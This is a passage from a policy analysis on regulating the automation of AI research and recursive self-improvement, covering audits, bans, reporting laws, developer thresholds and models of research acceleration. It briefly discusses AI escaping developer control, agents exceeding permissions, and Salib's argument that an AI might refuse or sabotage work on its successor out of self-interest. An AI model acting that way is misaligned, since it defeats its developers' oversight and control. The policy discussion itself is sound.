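Comprehension audits move the line from how much AI does to how much people know, but the sorites problem remains. A team that can answer every question about its work understands it, and a team that can answer none does not, but no single question marks where understanding begins. Auditors still have to decide whether a gap is minor, significant or critical.

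Two competent auditors could easily disagree. The proposed pilot would be considered a success if auditors agreed on 90% of the ratings of individual topics. Each audit covers five topics, so if disagreements are independent, two auditors who agree at that rate would differ on at least one topic in 41% of audits. Failing one topic can be enough to fail the whole audit.

This is still a better place for the line. Universities and aviation authorities have plenty of experience in testing whether people know enough to pass, but nobody has much experience in judging whether AI has done half of a company's research. Attempts to game the rule would also do less harm. The obvious way to prepare for surprise examinations is to make sure that researchers understand their work, which is the purpose of the law, whereas hiring data labellers to get below a cap on AI's share of the work achieves nothing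 useful.

But studying a result may not always be enough, because automated research could become harder for people to understand, for example by using novel mathematics, as Chan and colleagues note. If nobody at the company could follow a result, the audit would stop its use even if it was correct and safe. Whether this is a flaw depends on whether AI can be trusted to check AI. Chan and colleagues think automated tools might do oversight better or more cheaply than people. Bodkin and colleagues want to keep the human requirement until somebody has made a strong case that a system is safe without it. That seems sensible while methods for checking AI with AI remain unproven, but a rule requiring human understanding could eventually become a ban on the most advanced automated research.

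### Banning research loops without people

Some lawmakers want to start with a ban. Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit models that recursively self-improve, according to CNBC's account of a summary of the bill, which Stan (2026) relays in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The bill would also prohibit models that rewrite their basic goals, or the controls that contain them and shut them down, without a person's involvement. Developers could resume such work once federal safeguards were in place and an agency had approved it, so a permit system would eventually replace the ban.

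The bill would make it a crime for employees to disable safeguards, kill switches, logging or containment systems, or to knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. A prosecutor could prove such acts much more easily than excessive automation, because they involve a particular person doing a particular thing. Independent auditors inside every frontier developer would report directly to the agency, and would be well placed to conduct comprehension audits too.

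Representative Greg Casar has moved towards a similar idea. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which he proposed with Sanders, would outlaw systems based on what they can do, including any that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to the magazine Reason. Such a ban could let human researchers build a very capable system but stop a much weaker one from improving itself.

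California may act first. The San Francisco Focal's *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that State Senator Jerry McNerney has introduced a bill to temporarily pause the development of recursive self-improvement. Another of his bills would require outside evaluators to oversee AI development continuously. KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) adds that the package covers emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI.

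All these bans still need a definition of self-improvement that excludes ordinary tools without letting a company avoid the ban by adding one person who clicks "approve". A ban with that loophole would require less of people than mandatory review does, even though it sounds much stricter.

A statute banning research loops without people would probably also need to apply only above a minimum amount of computing. Otherwise, it would cover hobby-scale projects along with a frontier developer's next model. For example, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has published a program that lets agents automatically run experiments on a small language model using a single chip.

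A drafter could combine the ban with comprehension audits by counting a loop as human-led only if the people responsible could pass an examination on what it has done. A frontier developer could then let its agents work overnight, as long as somebody could explain their changes before the agents built on them. The law would still have to set a limit on how long the agents may run between explanations. A one-day limit would require people to keep up with the research almost as it happens, while a one-month limit could let agents go through many rounds of improvement before anybody had to understand the first.

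## Reporting and case-by-case judgement instead of a fixed line

All the rules described so far require someone to choose a number, even if only for how long agents may run before a person must explain their work. Some people think it is too early to choose. They would postpone the fixed line or do without it, and instead have companies report how they use AI in research or have an authority judge each new model individually.

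### What AI researchers think of red lines

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered, among other topics, red lines, meaning limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when crossed. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier developers, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

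The team invited 182 people it found through papers on self-improvement, conference workshops and personal contacts, so those who accepted had probably already thought about the subject. This makes it hard to generalise from the finding that 20 of the 25 participants ranked automated AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The study is more useful for the reasons they gave.

The interviewees were split on red lines. A forecasting researcher said that concrete lines become "decoupled" from the danger. A researcher at a frontier developer expected verification to be "a nightmare", and some thought that enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Another worry was that a line could come too early and hold back useful work, or come too late to be useful. A former frontier researcher saw some merit in red lines, calling them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most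 trustworthy".

According to the study's summary, almost all participants favoured measures to increase transparency. But the detailed results mention only five who expressed a clear preference for transparency over rigid thresholds, often unprompted. These findings are compatible if many of the others wanted reporting and had no objection to a fixed line. The study is therefore much stronger evidence of support for reporting than of support for reporting instead of a fixed line.

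One participant predicted that AI might reach a near-term threshold and that this would be "not that big of a deal". In the summer of 2025, a line at 80% AI-written code might have looked prudent. Anthropic had passed it by May 2026 without a catastrophe, so the prediction has held up fairly well. However, METR's estimate that the company's progress has roughly doubled suggests the change matters more than the participant predicted.

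The interviews also suggest that governments can't just study the products on sale. Seventeen of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve advanced research systems for internal use. The usual reasons were that a release would help competitors and that serving customers takes computing power away from research.

### Looking before legislating

The policy writer Dean Ball makes a fuller case for waiting in two essays from February 2026. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, he argues that almost all of the automation of AI research will happen out of public view and that its effects are very uncertain. He imagines a laboratory with 1,000 technical staff, of whom 800 look for efficiency gains within current methods and 200 explore new ones. Amodei has estimated the usual efficiency gain from human-led work at about 400% a year. If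 ten times as many researchers found ten times as much, the gain would be 4,000%. Ball thinks this is unlikely, because people may already be finding most of the practical gains, and he also considers 800% or even 480%.

A legislature that expected 4,000% might reasonably want a ban, and one that expected 480% might not want a law at all. Ball therefore opposes mandatory safety standards for now. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he doubts that officials could design good standards and thinks trying would probably make safety practices worse. He also expects advanced AI to change which standards are possible and desirable.

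But he doesn't want the public to take companies at their word. He compares that to a law making Walmart publish its accounts in a world without auditors to check them. He proposes that private organisations, under federal oversight, verify whether developers keep their promises and report to the government on how automated research is affecting the economy and national security. An insurer could require such checks before covering a developer, so this could start without a new law. (Ball discloses a small stake in a startup that works on AI insurance.) He admits that the verifiers could become too friendly with the industry or cost too much for new companies, and that the checks could become a formality.

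A further problem with checking companies against their own promises is that a developer can pass by promising very little. Financial auditors apply accounting standards that the audited company did not write, but AI research has no equivalent standards yet.

### Whether self-improvement is the right target

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, law professor Salib (2024) gives a different reason for hesitating. The usual argument for fearing advanced AI is that a very capable system can have bad goals, that almost any goal gives it reasons to protect itself and gather resources, and that making its goals match its maker's (alignment) is hard. Salib points out that the same argument applies when the maker is an AI.

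Suppose a system designed to maximise paper clips builds a more capable one and copies its own goal into it. If the goal counts only the clips a system makes itself, the two compete for the same steel, and the newer one is stronger. A system that could foresee this would have a good reason not to build its successor. When Salib speaks of AI "fearing" improvement, he means only that it would act as if it did.

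Whether an AI system would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk, and to align a successor. A system that could improve itself but did not recognise the risk would go ahead, and so would one that had solved alignment. Salib thinks it more likely that systems will recognise the risk before they can solve it, as humans have. He predicts that progress will level off for a time around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". He also argues that AI systems could cooperate better than people do to avoid an arms race.

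Salib wants governments to concentrate on dangers that can arise without AI self-improvement, such as hacking, deception and the misuse of AI to make weapons. He doesn't conclude that they should regulate less.

Salib's argument applies best to a system that decides for itself whether to build a successor. In today's laboratories, people make that decision and assign the work to agents, so a reluctant system would have to refuse or sabotage its task, and the company could then retrain it. The recent acceleration at Anthropic looks nothing like a plateau, though Salib could reply that AI systems do not yet make these decisions. Lawmakers who accept his argument should worry less about a system starting a runaway loop on its own initiative, but they would still have to deal with companies that are building the loop on purpose.

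### Who reports, and who decides

The most direct attempt to collect evidence is the monitoring bill from Representative George Whitesides, which he and Representative Pat Harrigan introduced in August 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (2026) would place its conditions on the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that signs testing agreements with developers. The director could not agree to evaluate a frontier model before deployment unless the developer undertook to disclose, on request, how far AI had helped to develop it. Evaluators could ask for

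- any metric of this that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business,
- an estimate of how far AI did the work without human review, and
- an account of how the developer reached that estimate.

The list only gives examples, so evaluators could ask for more. They would also have to test whether the model can do AI research autonomously, and NIST would assess the trends.

The bill would not require anyone to act on a developer's answers, however alarming. *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (Office of Rep. Pat Harrigan, 2026) stresses that the bill creates no new mandates and that working with NIST stays voluntary. A developer that disliked the questions could decline the testing, and one that kept no metrics would have none to hand over. The bill also does not define "human review", so a developer might count an employee clicking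 "approve". Because the questions are part of pre-deployment testing, developers might never be asked about an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is compulsory for developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions the criticism that such thresholds create a regulatory cliff. Even a reporting law needs a line, but the line in SB 53 only determines who has to report.

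The larger developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act is very similar. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) adds that Illinois has enacted a law of the same general type, with safety frameworks and incident reporting.

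SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by outcomes, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, after a model helps make a weapon, commits serious crimes without human oversight or escapes its developer's control. It does not require companies to report how much of their research AI does, so a company could automate nearly all its research without mentioning it in these summaries if it saw no link to such an event.

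Ball's main criticism of SB 53 and RAISE is that nobody routinely checks whether companies follow their frameworks. Within a day of OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a watchdog called The Midas Project accused the company of breaking SB 53. OpenAI had voluntarily published its safety policy for over two years, but the law now required the company to follow it, and no trusted institution existed to interpret its ambiguous passages. Hyperdimensional recounts that early drafts of both laws required audits. The drafts didn't settle who would qualify as an auditor or who would check the auditors, and legislators removed the audit provisions.

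The European Union's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter must assess the risk of losing control of their most capable models, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities to consider. Signatories define their own levels of risk and explain to the European Commission's AI Office why they find a model acceptable. The Commission can then request more information or evaluate the model itself. These duties mainly concern models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

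Case-by-case approval goes further than any of these. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in December, as a full licensing regime. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve each advanced model before release, using evaluations from independent verification organisations. This would write the administration's present practice into law. But if approval is required only for release, a developer could spend months using an unapproved model to build the next one.

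The SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft that would also allow speed limits, would address this by placing government evaluators inside companies to test models, including before internal use. It would let the government require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Officials would decide when to use this power, so developers could not tell from the statute alone how much automation was legal.

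| Instrument | Who judges | On what evidence | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act (bill) | NIST | The developer's metrics and estimates, and tests of the model | An assessment of trends |
| SB 53 and RAISE (state laws) | The developer | Its own risk assessments | Fines for breaking its framework or making false statements |
| EU code (voluntary) | The developer, then the AI Office | The developer's model reports and outside evaluations | Requests for information, or enforcement of the AI Act |
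| MONITOR Act (bill) | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluations by independent organisations | Refusal to allow release |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Department | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | A block on use or release, or a required level of oversight |

Case-by-case approval is a standard in Kaplow's sense, because the developer learns what it requires only after building the model. Earlier decisions can make later ones more predictable, as in the courts, but only if the regulator publishes its reasons. Developers would want much of that reasoning kept secret.

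### How Anthropic's judgement has worked in practice

Anthropic has tried both fixed lines and judgement in its own policies. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if its models became too capable for those safeguards. Later versions drew two lines for AI research. A model crossed the first if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the second if it brought about as much progress in one year as would take two at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. Anthropic estimated that pace at about 35-fold growth in effective compute a year, so two years of progress meant roughly 35²-fold growth, which it rounded to 1,000-fold.

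In February 2026, the company replaced most of the fixed requirements with regular risk reports and recommendations. A developer whose model reaches a threshold should now make a strong argument that the risks are under control, but need not adopt a particular list of safeguards.

This flexibility has had benefits. When Claude Opus 4.6 scored just above the threshold on one test, Anthropic could also consider its staff's doubts about the model, which a mechanical rule would have excluded. METR's review supported Anthropic's low estimate of the risk. After its previous model, Anthropic had also decided to write sabotage risk reports for more capable models without first settling whether they had crossed the entry-level line. This was a sensible use of effort because the safety work was worth doing either way.

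Critics charge that companies loosen their thresholds as models approach them, and the record gives this some support. Anthropic's threshold used to be AI that could replace one junior researcher, and is now AI that could replace the company's entire research staff. Anthropic can therefore truthfully say that a model is not close to the threshold, even while many of its engineers expect AI to replace junior colleagues soon. Anthropic has also weakened its promise to pause, because it no longer commits to the full standard if its competitors ignore it.

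The change to the second line is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's current example, a doubled pace means 81-fold growth, far below 1,000. If the real figure is similar, the revision made this line easier to cross. The company may simply have learned that its earlier figures were poor. People tend to discover a threshold's faults when they get near it, because that is when they first have to apply it.

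So the timing of a revision does not prove bad faith. But an outsider can hardly tell a correction from an excuse when the same company writes the threshold, gathers the evidence and announces whether the threshold has been crossed. A law could allow revisions and still make abuse harder, for example by requiring a developer that changes a threshold to publish its reasons and keep reporting against the old one for another year.

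### Whether reports would ever lead to action

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many other groups told US Senate leaders in a letter that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards. They want the government to set the standards and independent auditors to check compliance. Their objection applies fully to the Monitoring Act. If NIST learned that AI had done 95% of a developer's research without human review, the bill would allow it to do no more than record this as a trend.

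Calls for more evidence can also become a habit. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises the reluctance to adopt firm policies before there is compelling evidence, and notes that people who call for evidence do not always say what should happen next. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report that preceded SB 53, avoids part of this problem by counting prediction and technical analysis as evidence, along with harms already observed. On that view, a legislature may act before a disaster.

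Supporters of case-by-case judgement reply that a trigger chosen today would probably be a bad one. Ten plausible measures gave the invented laboratory scores between 0% and 92%, and nobody yet knows which of them, if any, rises with the danger. A bad number in a statute is also hard to remove, because companies organise their work around it and those who would lose from a change will lobby against it.

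Both sides have a point, but the reply justifies only a short delay. Quarterly reporting would have produced only two or three reports while Claude went from leading almost none of Anthropic's research to leading about a quarter of it. Two years of data collection followed by two years of drafting would produce a rule that no longer fit the industry.

A statute can also combine reporting with a deadline. It might require an outside audit once AI leads half of a developer's research tasks, with this provisional trigger taking effect after twelve months unless the regulator has adopted a better one. The provisional number would be somewhat arbitrary, but an audit is a mild consequence, and developers would have a reason to supply good data quickly because that would be the only way to get a more accurate rule. A weaker version would require the regulator to respond publicly to each report and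 say whether it intends to act and why.

### What a report would need to contain

Reports can support a later trigger only if they are comparable over time and between companies. Each developer would have to use the same task list and definition of a researcher. Each would also have to report the number of agent workdays, human workdays and tasks at each rating, as well as percentages, so that a regulator could later recalculate the shares using a different formula. The reports should also cover every model in internal use and give the date when researchers started using it.

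"Without human review" needs a definition too. A developer could state separately how much work nobody looked at, how much a person approved, and how much a person examined closely enough to explain. It should also say how it made each estimate.

The hardest part is connecting these figures to danger. Five developers reporting every quarter would produce 20 reports a year, probably without a single catastrophe among them. If the true chance of a catastrophe per report were *p*, the chance of 20 quiet ones would be

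(1 − *p*)²⁰,

which stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 14%. A year of reports without a catastrophe would thus be compatible with a terrible level of risk, even if the reports were independent of each other, which they would not be.

Regulators therefore need to know about smaller failures, which happen often enough to count. Developers could report agents that exceeded their permissions, serious faults found after approval, and work that nobody on the team could explain. They could also plant errors in AI-written code and record how many the reviewers miss. If reviewers missed 2% of the planted errors at laboratories where AI led a fifth of the tasks, and 10% where it led two fifths, regulators would have a reason to set an audit trigger between those two shares of AI-led tasks. They could move the trigger when the miss rate changed.

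## Does the danger rise smoothly or jump?

If the danger from automating AI research jumps at some level of automation, the law has a natural place for a cutoff. Tests with planted errors might reveal such a jump. If the danger rises smoothly, any cutoff is a convention, like a speed limit, and duties that increase with automation fit better.

The Georgetown workshop gives some support to both views. Toner and colleagues expect the two main risks, weaker oversight and less time to respond, to grow as automation increases, which suggests a smooth rise. But their most troubling scenarios involve runaway recursive self-improvement. Participants with strong views tended to expect either rapid progress towards very advanced AI or a much earlier plateau.

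### The bottleneck formula

Suppose a research project used to take a year, and AI takes over tasks that made up a share *f* of that time. If AI does them *s* times as fast, they now take *f*/*s* of a year. The other tasks still take 1 − *f*, so the whole project runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*).

This is Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that the parts of a program that cannot run in parallel limit the gain from extra processors. The calculation for mandatory review was a special case, in which review was the only slow part. If AI works 20 times as fast as people, the formula gives:

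| Share of the old working time that AI takes over | Speed-up | Speed-up if AI were infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 6.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 16.8 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | No limit |

These numbers don't jump, but the curve gets much steeper. Going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.04 to the speed-up, while going from 98% to 99% adds 2.3. The speed-up depends mainly on how much work is left for people, since halving that work nearly doubles the speed as long as AI is much faster than they are. A legislature that wants each tier to mark a similar acceleration should therefore put its lines at about 50%, 75% and 87.5%, rather than at 25%, 50% and 75%.

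The share *f* has to be measured in *time*, using how long the tasks took before AI did them. If writing code took up a quarter of a laboratory's time and AI now writes 92% of the code, *f* is only 23% and the laboratory works about 1.3 times as fast as before.

The formula also assumes that tasks happen one after another. If researchers used to draw charts while the next experiment was running, automating the charts saves no time. But people whose tasks AI has taken over can help with the remaining tasks, so the project may go faster than the formula predicts.

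The formula also leaves out new tasks. Chan and colleagues expect that people may shift towards checking that AI has designed and run experiments correctly. If this checking takes 5% of the original project time, the speed-up at 90% automation falls from 6.9 to 5.1. AI may also do useful work that nobody would have done before, like the 800 software fixes at Anthropic. The formula doesn't count this work because it took up none of the original project time.

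Finally, *f* and *s* can change as technology improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two effects of better technology: each unit of computing supplies more AI research, which is like raising *s*, and the share of tasks only humans can do shrinks, which raises *f*. If people still do 10% of the work, making AI faster can speed up research at most tenfold, but AI that can take over half of that remaining work raises the limit to twentyfold.

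### When improvement feeds on itself

Amdahl's law describes a single gain, but an intelligence explosion requires gains that compound. Whether they do depends on how quickly research tools improve compared with how quickly the problems get harder.

Suppose it takes 12 months to double the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that a given result needs half as much computing. The doubling makes AI more capable, which makes research *y* times as productive. But the easiest ideas have now been used, so the next doubling takes *c* times as much work. It therefore takes 12 × *c*/*y* months, and progress speeds up only if *y* is greater than *c*.

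If *y* is 2 and *c* is 1.5, the doublings take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 months and so on. However many there are, they never add up to more than 48 months, so the model predicts infinite progress within four years. A real system would run into physical limits first. If *c* is 2.5 instead, the doublings take 12, 15 and almost 19 months, and progress keeps slowing down even though AI contributes more and more.

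Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, turn this into a condition that one can try to measure:

*R* × *U* × *P* > 1.

*R* is the return to research, which they estimate by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. *U* is how strongly research effort responds to more capable AI, and *P* is how strongly AI capability responds to better algorithms. They put *R* at about 1 and *P* at about 6.5, so *U* has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must therefore make research at least 15% more productive. Based on engineers' reports of their own productivity, they roughly estimate that each point has added about 9% since coding agents appeared.

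The product is then about 0.6, well short of a self-sustaining acceleration. But Cunningham and colleagues also find that *U* has been rising, and their September paper predates METR's assessment of Anthropic. The estimate of *R* is also uncertain, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, and another estimate they list is a tenfold improvement. With the tenfold figure and the other numbers unchanged, *R* is about 2.1, the required gain per point falls to 7%, and the acceleration is already self-sustaining. The available data therefore don't settle whether the acceleration is self-sustaining yet.

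The point where acceleration becomes self-sustaining is the best candidate for a natural cutoff, but it would be awkward to use in a statute because it doesn't correspond to any particular share of automation. Acceleration could fade even under full automation if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, and it could become self-sustaining while people were still doing some of the work.

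Nothing dramatic would happen on the day AI crossed the threshold between a loop that slows down and one that speeds up. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the sixth takes 11.4 months in a loop where each doubling takes 1% less time than the last, and 12.6 months in one where each takes 1% more. METR's estimates of pace vary so much with the method that a regulator would probably not notice the difference for years, although the first loop eventually explodes and the second dies away.

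An acceleration might also be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues think AI will probably help with some parts of model training more than others, which could produce "growth spurts". For example, if code uses chips at 50% of their potential, AI can at most double its efficiency, and after that progress depends on something else. They also distinguish narrow abilities useful for improving algorithms from broader ones that matter in the rest of the economy. AI might get better at optimising code very quickly without getting better at much else. A jump in the speed of AI research would then not immediately bring an equal jump in danger.

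### Whether scarce chips would prevent a take-off

The main argument against a software-driven take-off is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. A million brilliant AI researchers would achieve little if they had to wait for the same computers.

How serious this is depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. At 0, extra researchers are useless without extra chips. At 1 or above, enough researchers can make up for any shortage. In between there is a ceiling. In a standard economic model where both inputs start out equally important and the number of chips is fixed, no amount of labour can speed research up by more than

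2^(σ/(1 − σ)).

| σ | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | No limit |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 32 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the second row, which gives a maximum of about 30 times the current pace. That limit is a bottleneck in the economic sense, but a regulator would still face two and a half years of progress, at today's pace, in a single month.

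Attempts to measure σ have been inconclusive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it with two models. In the baseline model, labour and computing are strong substitutes, so a take-off could happen without more chips. In the alternative model, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more computing as AI models grow, σ is close to 0. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

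Time can be a bottleneck, as chips can. *Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post that predicts a slow take-off, points out that each new model takes weeks to months to build, much of it spent waiting for training to finish. If a generation takes 20 weeks and six of those are training, even infinitely fast researchers could speed up development by a factor of only 3.3. People will also remain a bottleneck if AI still lacks research taste, and Epoch AI's October experiment on inventing a training method suggests that it may.

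However, the supply of chips is not fixed. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes with regret in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check this finding.

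Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must already be helping if it has doubled Anthropic's overall pace. Algorithms would then be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before, by the same arithmetic as in Anthropic's doubling test. If computing power for experiments matters as much as labour in improving algorithms, labour must have increased by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises Cotra's guess to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12 times.

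Cotra works at METR but did not contribute to its assessment. Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it also assumes that σ is 1. If σ were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double the rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra's figure of two to three times would then be hard to explain without a larger supply of chips for experiments.

There may well have been one. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has every reason to give them more chips. In one of the models discussed there, software progress is proportional to

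labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45.

With research computing unchanged, doubling the pace takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing grows along with labour, doubling both is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration, rather than the 80% that METR guessed. METR estimates that the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, so AI would have raised it to less than about 1.45 times. METR also found that training compute does not explain the acceleration, but this doesn't refute Tadepalli's argument, which concerns the chips used to run experiments. One could object that if AI made the extra chips worth buying, it indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too.

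The cause determines how much a legislature can achieve by limiting chips. The more progress depends on computing for experiments, the more effective a cap on research computing would be, which is why Tadepalli favours such rules. If AI labour can replace experiments, a cap slows progress much less, and the law has to restrict the use of AI in research directly.

### The November forecasts

METR's assessment had a large effect on forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the AI Futures Project also takes the assessment to imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI. Less than three months earlier, even the project's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

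All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow AI progress. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

They reached these dates by several methods:

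| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their main model, keeping only the runs with a 1.7-fold acceleration in November | February 2027 (median) |
| Straight-line extrapolation of recent progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extrapolation of the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

These methods are not independent. Most rely on data from Anthropic, and the main model is the one that had just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues suspect several causes of the error but reached no firm conclusion. If Tadepalli is right, the first row also starts from too high a number.

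The second row is more robust to that objection because it uses the recent pace of progress, whatever caused it. It is also the most interesting row for lawmakers because it assumes no further acceleration. On this forecast, AI still overtakes the best human researchers within a year. Smooth progress can be fast, so lawmakers may have little time to legislate even if there is no explosion.

Progress that is smooth inside a company can also look like a jump from outside. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models could see one sudden step, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. Someone who also looked at the internal models would see a sustained acceleration. Toner and colleagues warn of a more extreme case, in which research speeds up enormously in secret and the public notices little until the resulting systems start operating in the outside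 world. A trigger based on released models would then take effect all at once and too late, even if the danger had been rising smoothly.

### One cutoff, tiers or a sliding scale

In *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014), the law professor Adam Kolber distinguishes smooth laws from bumpy ones. A law is smooth if a gradual change in what someone does leads to a gradual change in the legal result, and bumpy if a tiny change can lead to a very different result. Negligence is bumpy, since a driver who was just careful enough owes nothing and one who was slightly less careful may owe millions. Kolber argues that when what a law is meant to respond to varies smoothly, a bumpy law needs some justification, such as being easier to administer.

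Bumpy laws also change behaviour near the threshold. Many French labour laws, including the duty to have a works council, apply only to firms with at least 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen, 2016) found far more firms with 49 employees than with 50, and estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour.

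AI developers would presumably bunch as well. If an outside audit became compulsory once AI did 50% of the research, several companies might report 49%. Whether this is a problem depends on what the rule is for. France did not want its firms to stay small, so bunching there is a pure loss. If a legislature bans automation above 50%, a developer that really stops at 49% is doing what the law intended. But an audit requirement is meant to produce information, and the regulator would most need information about the companies at 49%.

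A sliding scale removes the incentive to bunch just below a threshold. For example, a law could require 5/(1 − *f*) comprehension audits per quarter, where *f* is AI's share of the work measured by time. That makes 10 audits at 50%, 50 at 90% and 100 at 95%. This matches the bottleneck formula, because the number of audits doubles whenever the remaining human share halves. Going from 49% to 50% would add only a fifth of an audit, so hardly anyone would bother to stay below 50%.

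Sliding duties require accurate measurement for every company, whereas a single cutoff requires it only for companies near the line. The measurement would have to be very accurate above 90%, where a company at 95% could avoid about 17 audits by persuading the regulator it was at 94%. Some duties also can't vary by degree. For example, a regulator either allows a company to use a model or doesn't.

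Tiers are a compromise between a single threshold and a sliding scale. Requirements increase in several small steps instead of one large one. Companies may still stay just below each step, but they gain less by doing so. With enough tiers, the result is close to a sliding scale and easier to administer.

Neither works well if the danger jumps. A company that expects to win the race to superhuman AI would pay for 100 audits, or 1,000. A ban would work better in that case, but regulators could know that there is a jump without knowing where it is. Suppose experts think it could be anywhere between 60% and 100% automation, with every level equally likely. A ban at 80% would have a 50% chance of coming too late. Reducing that chance to 10% would mean starting the ban at 64%, where it would probably forbid a lot of harmless research.

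So uncertainty about the jump is a reason to combine graded duties with a ban. The duties could start early, when mistakes do little harm, and give the regulator the information it needs to decide where the ban should begin. The ban would still have to take effect before anyone was sure that the feedback loop could sustain itself, because by then it might be moving too fast for the law to keep up.

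### Observations that would settle the matter

Cunningham and colleagues list what companies would need to publish. The most important items are how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among people, data, experiments and running AI agents, and how many technical advances come from AI. Almost no public data exist on the cost of running agents for research. OpenAI has said only that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. Anthropic has made a start by publishing a measure of how it allocates computing.

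With those figures, a regulator could recalculate the feedback condition every quarter. If the boost to research productivity from each point on the capabilities index rose from 9% to 12% and then 15%, that would be a much better warning than a high share of AI-written code. The regulator would also have to update the other two terms, since a fall in the return to research could cancel out the gain.

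A company could test whether chips are the bottleneck by giving teams random amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour in place of extra people, or simply asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. The survey might not reveal much, because doubling labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.41 if σ is 1 and 1.33 if σ is 0.5, and no manager can guess that precisely. Yet adding labour can speed up research without limit in the first case, but can at most double its speed in the second. With ten times the labour, the factors are 3.2 and 1.8, which are much easier to tell apart. If Cotra is right about the size of the current gains, companies already have the data for this test.

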